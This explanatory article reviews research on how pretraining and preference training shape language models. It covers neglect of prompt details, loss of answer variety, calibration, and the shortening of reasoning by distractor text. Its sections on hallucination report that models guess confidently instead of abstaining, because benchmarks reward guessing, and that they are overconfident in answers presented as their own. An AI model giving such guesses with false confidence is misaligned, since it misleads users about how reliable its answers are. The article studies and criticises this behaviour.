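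Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in seven open models. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, distance would make no difference. In fact, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The constraint only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount:

log odds of walking = preference for walking this distance − shift from the constraint

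The average shift ranged from 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, so the constraint multiplied the odds of driving by between about 7 and about 24,000. For six of the seven models, this wasn't enough to make them choose driving at short distances, and they switched only at some point between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because its preference for walking was already weak. The models do treat the detail as evidence, but in most of them the typical case outweighs it.

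The newest models in these experiments are from the first half of 2026. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, but on puzzles in their original form. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles that hobbyists had posted online, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. On the puzzles that came with hints from their creators, removing the hints lowered the score by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5, a net loss of only four and six puzzles. These drops suggest that both models use the hints, but they don't show whether the models would notice a changed word in a familiar puzzle.

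### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the average log probability of the actual next token across the training text. A pattern that appears 10,000 times therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one that appears once.

An ideal predictor would use rare details, expecting the horse after "rode out on Sunday" and something else after "rode out on Monday". But suppose that 999 of every 1,000 texts that begin like the cowboy riddle are the original riddle. A model that ignores the last word and always predicts the horse is wrong about one text in 1,000. Learning to tell the two endings apart would improve its average score very little, so training does little to teach the distinction.

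The recitation results fit this account, since a model was most likely to get an altered riddle wrong when it remembered the original best. Fascendini and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so the results don't show how much the later training adds.

### What preference training aims for

For preference training, one can work out exactly what the best possible result would look like. RLHF tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started with. For a given prompt, it maximizes

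Σ p_new(y) × r(y) − β × Σ p_new(y) × log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

Here y is a possible response, r(y) is its reward, and p_old and p_new are its probabilities before and after training. The first sum is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the probabilities, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that change.

The optimum follows in three steps:

1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every response: r(y) − β × log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) = constant.
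2. Rearranging gives log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) = r(y)/β − another constant.
3. Taking exponentials gives p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the same formula and note that DPO fits a model of this form directly. For two responses A and B, it becomes

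new odds = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

This looks like Bayes' rule, with the difference in reward in place of the evidence. Because β is small, modest differences in reward have large effects on the odds. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a reward difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

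All of this describes what perfect training would produce. Real training stops earlier, and a network can't set each probability separately, so actual models will be less extreme.

### When raters prefer what is familiar

Suppose that raters reward quality, but also like responses that feel familiar. If the old model's probability stands in for familiarity, the reward is

r(y) = quality(y) + α × log p_old(y)

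where α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this into the formula for the optimum, the familiarity term becomes another power of the old probability:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Take two equally good responses that the old model gives 70% and 30% of the time, and let α/β be 3. The exponent is then 4:

- familiar response: 0.7⁴ = 0.2401
- less familiar response: 0.3⁴ = 0.0081

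The familiar response ends up with a probability of 0.2401/0.2482, or about 97%, and the other with 3%, although the two are equally good. An α of only 0.3 is enough to produce this gap when β is 0.1.

Some evidence suggests that raters do have this preference, which researchers call typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to favor responses that base models consider more probable, even when the responses are equally correct. A scoring model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias. Whether the effect is large enough to matter depends on α, and the ratio of 3 above is only an illustration.

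Under the formula, typicality bias makes a model give the answer it already favoured more often, whether or not that answer reflects the details in the prompt. This is because the old probability is the probability given the whole prompt, including its details. If the old model brings up the horse 70% of the time when given the Monday version of the riddle, training raises this to 97% under the same assumptions. If it instead gives the plain answer 70% of the time, training raises the plain answer to 97%. The bias causes neglect of a detail only if the old model already gave that detail too little weight, which pretraining makes likely for rare variations on common patterns.

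### How a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2

Preference training can also narrow a model's answers when familiarity plays no part. Slocum and colleagues analyze what happens when raters simply disagree. The scoring model in RLHF assumes that if a share p of raters prefers A to B, then

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

If 60% prefer A, the difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Dividing by β is the same as raising the ratio of 1.5 to the power 1/β:

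new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/0.1) = old odds × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ old odds × 58

If the old model gave A and B equally often, the new one gives A about 98% of the time and B about 2%. An 80/20 split becomes roughly a million to one.

Typicality bias raises the model's earlier probabilities to a power, so it has no effect if both responses were equally likely to begin with. The effect described here raises the split among raters to a power instead, and it appears even when the responses start out equally likely. Both effects can occur at once.

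Amplifying a majority is sometimes useful. If 60% of raters spot the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably mostly by chance. Amplification does harm when the minority had a good reason for its choice. In their example, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model that always tries constructions will fail at a problem that needs coordinates, however many attempts it gets.

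Their remedy is to set the weight on variety separately from the weight on staying close to the old model. When they trained a small Mistral model with ordinary DPO and asked it for stories about a doctor, it often named the doctor Amelia. Their method produced more varied names, genders and family relationships. Making the DPO model choose its tokens more randomly also added variety, but filled some stories with gibberish.

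### Can the prompt still override the default?

A strong default does no harm if the prompt can change it. An assistant may reasonably suggest recipes with meat, as long as it stops when the user says they are vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training that strengthens a default also makes it harder to override. They trained the models themselves and tested them during training, so their study is the strongest evidence here that training can have this effect.

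They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each of the two options reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. There were six such differences. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, which makes 12 training runs. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 all received supervised fine-tuning on one side's answers. The experimenters also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF. They measured three things on questions that the training had left out:

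- the default, which is the side the model chooses with no instruction
- steerability, which is whether it can follow an instruction to answer from either side
- recognition, which is whether it can tell which option belongs to which side

With supervised fine-tuning, the default shifted almost completely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more slowly, but it fell with all three training methods. The drop was larger when the RLHF and DPO runs used a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. When steering failed, the models gave the trained side's answer regardless of which side the instruction specified. The effect carried over to questions about work and family, which the training had avoided.

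A model could fail here because it doesn't follow an instruction it understands, or because it can no longer tell what the instruction calls for. Recognition mostly declined together with steerability, which suggests the second explanation. The clearest test started from the final Llama-3.1 models, which scored near zero on both. After a small amount of training on recognition questions alone, both scores rose to over 90% on new questions, while the default changed little. Some of the improvement may have carried over from one type of prompt to the other because recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. Still, such a quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other side's view hard to reach but hadn't erased it. Free-form answers also support this, since some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for it.

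The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided. Developers of real assistants train for many aims, usually including following instructions, which probably protects steerability. The experiment shows that preference training can weaken the effect of an explicit instruction, but not how much it has done so in any commercial model. Because the prompts stated the desired perspective outright, it also doesn't test how models handle small details, like the day on which a cowboy leaves.

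Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to limit the narrowing. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training then settles on a compromise between that target and the ordinary optimum:

compromise share ∝ (ordinary share)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

Suppose ordinary training gives 98/2, the target is 50/50 and the weight w is one half. The two shares are then proportional to √(0.98 × 0.5) = 0.7 and √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1, so they are 87.5% and 12.5%. In a preliminary test, a practical version of this method moved a model's answers closer to the target on one cultural difference, while training still pushed the model towards one side of a second difference.

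### Fine-tuning can also restore variety

Skobelev and colleagues show that further training doesn't always narrow a model. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 1 means that the model varies as much as people do, and a higher ratio means that it repeats itself more. If people split 60/40 and a model 98/2, the probabilities are

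- people: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
- model: 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96

and the ratio is about 1.8.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small Gemma and Qwen assistants on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real people's answers, all four came close to 1 on all three surveys. The researchers also compared how similar solutions to programming problems were. There the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some varied more than human programmers, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. They also prove that the gap in variety is at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's, so it has to shrink as the model learns to predict those answers better.

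This doesn't contradict the results of Dierking and colleagues. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, but one trained on answers from a single side and the other on answers that varied the way people's do. Both sets of models moved towards the mix of answers in their training examples. Neither result shows that fine-tuning itself makes models' answers more or less varied.

A loss of variety also doesn't prove that a model neglects details. Imagine a model that always brings up the horse when the cowboy leaves on Sunday and always gives the plain answer when he leaves on Monday. Its answers to each question never vary, yet it uses the changed word perfectly. Another model might bring up the horse half the time in both versions, so its answers vary but the changed word has no effect on them. Variety is how much answers differ when the prompt stays the same, so it doesn't show whether a model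 uses a detail, which depends on how its answers differ when that detail changes.

Dierking and colleagues found that both declined together under one-sided training, but their definitions allow one to fall without the other. The link between the riddles and preference training is still a hypothesis. Running the 30 pairs on checkpoints of an open model such as Olmo 3, from before and after preference training, would test it directly.

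## Direct answers, guessing and calibration

A model that gives ten different answers to the same question probably has low confidence in each of them. The spread of its answers, which the last section treated as variety, is also a sign of its confidence. That confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right.

A "direct answer" can mean an answer without written reasoning, or an answer from a model that could have said "I don't know" or asked for more information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with just the number. In ten attempts it said 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

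They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Written reasoning wouldn't have helped, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday. The model should have declined to answer. (Models also answer too early in conversations, before the user has supplied all the details, as a later section describes.)

### What calibration measures

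A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

If a language model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is measured across many answers, and it differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

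The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The result depends on how researchers group the answers into confidence bins, and it doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

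The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

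For a language model, "confidence" itself can mean several things:

- **Token probability** is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test.
- **Sampled agreement** is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning.
- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. Most users only ever see stated confidence.

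### Confidence from repeated answers

Token probabilities work well when the answer is a single letter, but people can phrase a free answer in many ways. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets these replies:

- "Canberra", four times
- "It's Canberra", twice
- "The capital of Australia is Canberra", once
- "Sydney", twice
- "Melbourne", once

The most common wording accounts for only 40% of the replies, but seven out of ten replies mean Canberra. Grouping the replies by meaning gives Canberra as the model's answer, with a confidence of 0.7.

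In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call a model semantically calibrated if this kind of confidence matches its accuracy. Canberra is correct, but a single question can't show whether 0.7 was the right level of confidence. Testing that requires many questions on which the largest group has about 70% of the replies. If the largest group is right on only 60% of them, the model is overconfident by 10 points at that level. Ten replies give only a rough estimate of confidence, so Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 per question. For answers in words, they had another model group the replies by meaning.

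### Why a base model might be calibrated

Pretraining doesn't require a model to judge its own confidence, so it isn't obvious why the groups of answers should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that if a model were miscalibrated, training would have missed an easy way to improve it.

Take the model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every reply in the largest group by 6/7, and of every other reply by 4/3, would change the split from 70/30 to 60/40. The relative probabilities within each part stay the same, so only the split affects the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct text:

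- before: −0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 ≈ 0.696
- after: −0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.673

The argument then has three steps, with different levels of support:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this, along with a version for models that are nearly calibrated.
2. Pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption. An earlier theorem supports a weaker claim, that if a small network can represent an adjustment, finding the best of a set of slightly larger networks leaves nothing to gain from it.
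3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts to reply, how its replies will divide among the groups. Here they prove that such a model could carry out the adjustment with a small addition to its network, but not that training would find that addition.

The third step matters because the model has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token. The probability of starting with "Canberra" has to be multiplied by 6/7, and that of starting with "Sydney" by 4/3. If an opening like "The capital" leads to Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%, its factor is 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 1, so its probability stays the same and the adjustment happens at the name of the city. To apply the right factors, the model has to predict where each opening is likely to lead, but it doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

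The whole argument from pretraining to calibration is therefore a conjecture, and it covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail, for instance, on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

### Three predictions and their tests

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer briefly. Preference training and reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because they don't minimize the pretraining loss. Written reasoning can break it too, because a model usually can't predict the answer to a hard problem before working through it.

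Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four question sets, two on mathematics and two on factual knowledge. Every prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, written reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The table gives the calibration errors (a smoothed version of ECE) for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, mostly at competition level.

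| Reply | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Written reasoning | 0.203 | 0.126 |

The error of 0.947 may partly reflect which replies were counted. Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers excluded those replies. An error that large requires the remaining replies to nearly all agree and nearly all be wrong. In this example, reasoning improved the post-trained model's calibration but worsened the base model's.

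### Which part of post-training does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two did better. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same kind of loss as pretraining.

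The arithmetic in the last section suggests why preference training has this effect. Slocum and colleagues expect the optimum of RLHF or DPO to be overconfident for the same reason that it lacks variety. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 60% of such questions. If training raises the model's confidence in that answer to 98%, the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Typicality bias would have the same effect whenever the familiar answer was already the most common.

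*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an older study, found nearly the reverse. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B themselves and measured its token probabilities. Instruction tuning generally worsened the model's calibration, and RLHF afterwards did little further harm.

Several differences could explain this. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, LoRA also limited the harm from instruction tuning. The most harmful data were synthetic instructions that resembled one another, and calibration got worse with more passes through them. More varied instructions written by people did less damage. So supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration, at least when the data are narrow and the training is long, which means the type of loss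 isn't the only factor.

### Underconfidence after written reasoning

The base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts disagreed with it. If 60% of attempts agree on an answer and such answers are right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points.

This miscalibration is fairly harmless, because the most common answer is right more often than the confidence suggests. It also doesn't mean that reasoning made the answers worse. According to the theory, calibration suffers because reasoning lets a model reach answers it couldn't have predicted at the start. The post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems, where people are more likely to need a warning.

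To test this explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, straight away, which answers each model would give to a GSM8K problem and how often. Models were well calibrated when this prediction was easy to learn. It was hard to learn for the models that reasoned in writing, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. These results cover only one family of models and one test, but they support the part of the theory that distinguishes it from a general claim that reasoning harms calibration.

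### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

A base model that never learned someone's birthday can be calibrated and still nearly always wrong. If it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, its confidence is exactly right, but the date it writes is almost certainly false. A reader can't tell from a single answer that the model is guessing, but would see the dates vary if the question were repeated.

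Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. A calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to answer at least 20% of questions about birthdays falsely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the argument that doesn't include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

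This limit doesn't apply to every model. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fails at predicting text. Post-training could teach an assistant to answer only the questions it can answer correctly, even if its probabilities then match the training text less closely. So there must be another reason why assistants still guess.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because of how tests are scored. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" even when p is small, as with a guess at someone's birthday. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

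Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is greater than zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for 75%.) The table shows the expected score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

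| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and abstain when it is 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question because it helps determine whether the model should answer. They also want to change how the main tests are scored rather than add specialized tests, which developers can ignore.

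The mathematics is simple and correct, but it describes an incentive to guess, not what causes a particular model to do so. Tests influence which models developers keep and release, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers creates the same incentive if it gives no reward for abstaining. To measure how much guessing this incentive causes, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model, one trained with a penalty for errors and one without.

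The argument is a better explanation of why a model answers than of why it sounds certain. If a grader accepts "probably 10 September, but I'm not sure" as correct, expressing doubt doesn't lower the model's score.

### What models do when the prompt states the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. They told the models how much credit "I don't know" would earn. Giving 75% credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

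The models abstained more often as this credit rose, so by the test in the first section they used the instruction. But they didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, and would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, the models were supposed to answer only when more than 75% sure. A score below zero means they gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. With a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right.

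SimpleQA is deliberately hard, which makes errors more likely. But difficulty alone doesn't have to cause overconfidence, since the base models Nakkiran and colleagues tested were calibrated on it. The comparison is loose because they measured agreement among sampled answers, while the scores here depend on whether a model attempts an answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent, which amounts to measuring sampled agreement with two samples. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so the more careful system looked worse. When the prompt stated the scoring, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.)

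The way a benchmark is scored can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured token probabilities on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They ran the post-trained versions with a plain prompt and with the chat format, which marks each part of the text as the user's or the assistant's. These are the averages:

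| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

In the paper, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. In relative terms, accuracy rose by about 5%, while calibration error roughly tripled. The chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

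The effect varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, post-training raised the error from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the change to instruction tuning, but the assistants had usually had other post-training too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

Even before post-training, a model with good token probabilities could state its confidence poorly. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an error of 0.10 when measured by its token probabilities, but 0.52 when it had to state a percentage for each option.

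The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four options filled in, either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked for its confidence in three ways. The table shows how many points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the assistant's reply.

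| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the open models' totals averaged 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers, and 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

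Higher confidence in an answer that appears to be the model's own has some justification, since these models normally answer about 73% of MMLU questions correctly. In this test, however, the experimenters presented every option in turn as the model's answer, so only 25% of those answers were right. That mismatch may explain part of the measured overconfidence, but probably not all of it, because the effect also appeared on tests without fixed options, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the answers as self-generated. On an open-ended version of MMLU, presenting the answer as the model's own raised the calibration error by 6 to 18 points.

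They contrast this effect with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. But the experiment is a weak test of sycophancy, because the user's message presented the answer as part of a question "with answer", not as the user's belief. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer".

Before asking a model how confident it is, a user can move the model's answer into the user's message. This usually makes the model's confidence more accurate and requires no retraining, but it doesn't remove whatever made the model overconfident.

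### Rewards for honest confidence

Training could address the cause more directly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the scoring models in RLHF often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are right, so training on these scores teaches the language model to be overconfident. One remedy is to correct the scoring model.

Another is to reward stated confidence with the Brier score. If a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of q, its expected penalty is

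p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The expected penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.40 if it states 100% confidence, 0.25 at 50% and 0.24 at 60%. With this penalty alone, a model could give an obviously wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Adding 1 point for a right answer removes that incentive. When q = p, the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

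Slocum and colleagues' method for keeping answers varied also improved the calibration of token probabilities on multiple-choice tests. At one setting, it makes a model's probabilities follow the split among raters, apart from the influence of the original model. This calibrates the model to people's preferences, so its probabilities match the truth only as well as the raters' preferences do.

Thinking may make a model's stated confidence more accurate, as Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, even though it can make agreement between sampled answers a less reliable guide to accuracy. Both effects are possible because Nakkiran and colleagues' theory depends on what a model can predict before it starts, while a model that states its confidence after thinking has its working in the context, including any failed attempts and doubts. It could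 use these to judge its answer, although a model doesn't always use what it has written (see the section on written reasoning).

There is little evidence about the strongest current models. GPT-5.2 and the four models tested with stated penalties are now several releases old. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had compared the model's calibration before and after post-training.

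## Irrelevant and misleading material in the prompt

A model's confidence can depend on text unrelated to the question. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) had Qwen3-32B rate its own unfinished solutions to mathematics problems. The model gave the highest rating to 85% of the solutions when the prompt included 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and to 41% of the same solutions when it didn't.

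The plays are a distractor in this experiment. Distractors are also common in ordinary prompts. They can be earlier questions in a long chat, a search result about the wrong person, or a user's mistaken guess.

### Unrelated text shortens the reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues gave five reasoning models the same problems in four ways: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, after a different problem earlier in the chat, and beside a second problem in the same message. They used 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two results on GPQA-Diamond show how differently accuracy can respond:

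| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with extra text | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens with extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, after Shakespeare | 78.3% | 57.6% | 10,762 | 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after another problem | 89.6% | 88.7% | 12,927 | 3,334 |

One study made 30 comparisons between models given a problem alone and models given the same problem with other material in the prompt. With the added material, reasoning was shorter in 29 comparisons and accuracy was lower in 29, though sometimes by less than a point. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less reasoning, the largest cut in the study, and lost less than a point of accuracy, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote 66% less and lost almost 21 points.

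Models can evidently do without some of the reasoning they write when given a problem on its own. But when two of the models attempted 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard problems.

The models didn't mistake Shakespeare for part of the task. Qwen3-32B's reasoning referred to the plays only briefly, to dismiss them. In one case it wondered whether the problem came from *Coriolanus*, decided that it didn't, and went on with the mathematics. It also needed nearly as much reasoning as before to reach a first candidate answer. Most of the shortening came afterwards, when it would normally check its work. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the averages were:

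- up to the first candidate answer: 797 tokens alone, 698 after Shakespeare (12% fewer)
- after the first candidate answer: 2,624 tokens alone, 1,677 after Shakespeare (36% fewer)

The model might have checked less because of something in the reasoning it had already written. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue the same partial reasoning for 64 tokens, with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%.

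The model used the plays by the definition in the first section, because removing them changed what it wrote. So its remarks that they were irrelevant don't show that they had no effect. But the result varies between models. In the same test, Gemma 4 31B ended its reasoning 16.1% of the time both with and without Shakespeare, while an earlier problem in the chat raised the figure to 32.9%.

### Prompt length and training stage

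The more unrelated text a prompt contains, the more it shortens a model's reasoning. A few hundred tokens of it cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 18%, and much longer text cut it by about half. With thinking mode off, the longer text shortened the model's responses by only 19%.

The subject of the preceding text mattered little. GPT-OSS-120B solved 73.8% of the olympiad problems when they were presented alone, 64.0% when they followed text by Shakespeare, and 63.5% when they followed a collection of olympiad lemmas and proofs.

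Rodionov and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on MATH-500. The first three rows are successive stages of the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy alone | After Shakespeare | Tokens alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 94.5% | 91.4% | 2,671 | 1,908 |
| Think, after DPO | 93.5% | 91.0% | 3,051 | 2,437 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 95.2% | 93.2% | 3,664 | 2,859 |
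| Instruct | 91.2% | 89.8% | 925 | 1,162 |

At the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, reasoning shrank by 29%, 20% and 22% respectively. The last two stages therefore neither created nor removed the effect. The Instruct model, which has no thinking mode, wrote longer responses after Shakespeare text. Without a checkpoint from before fine-tuning, it's unclear whether the Think model's behavior began there or in pretraining.

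The missing checks explain only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning Gemma had written about olympiad problems with Shakespeare's plays earlier in the prompt, and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with the plays removed, close to the 72.7% Gemma had scored when given the problems alone.

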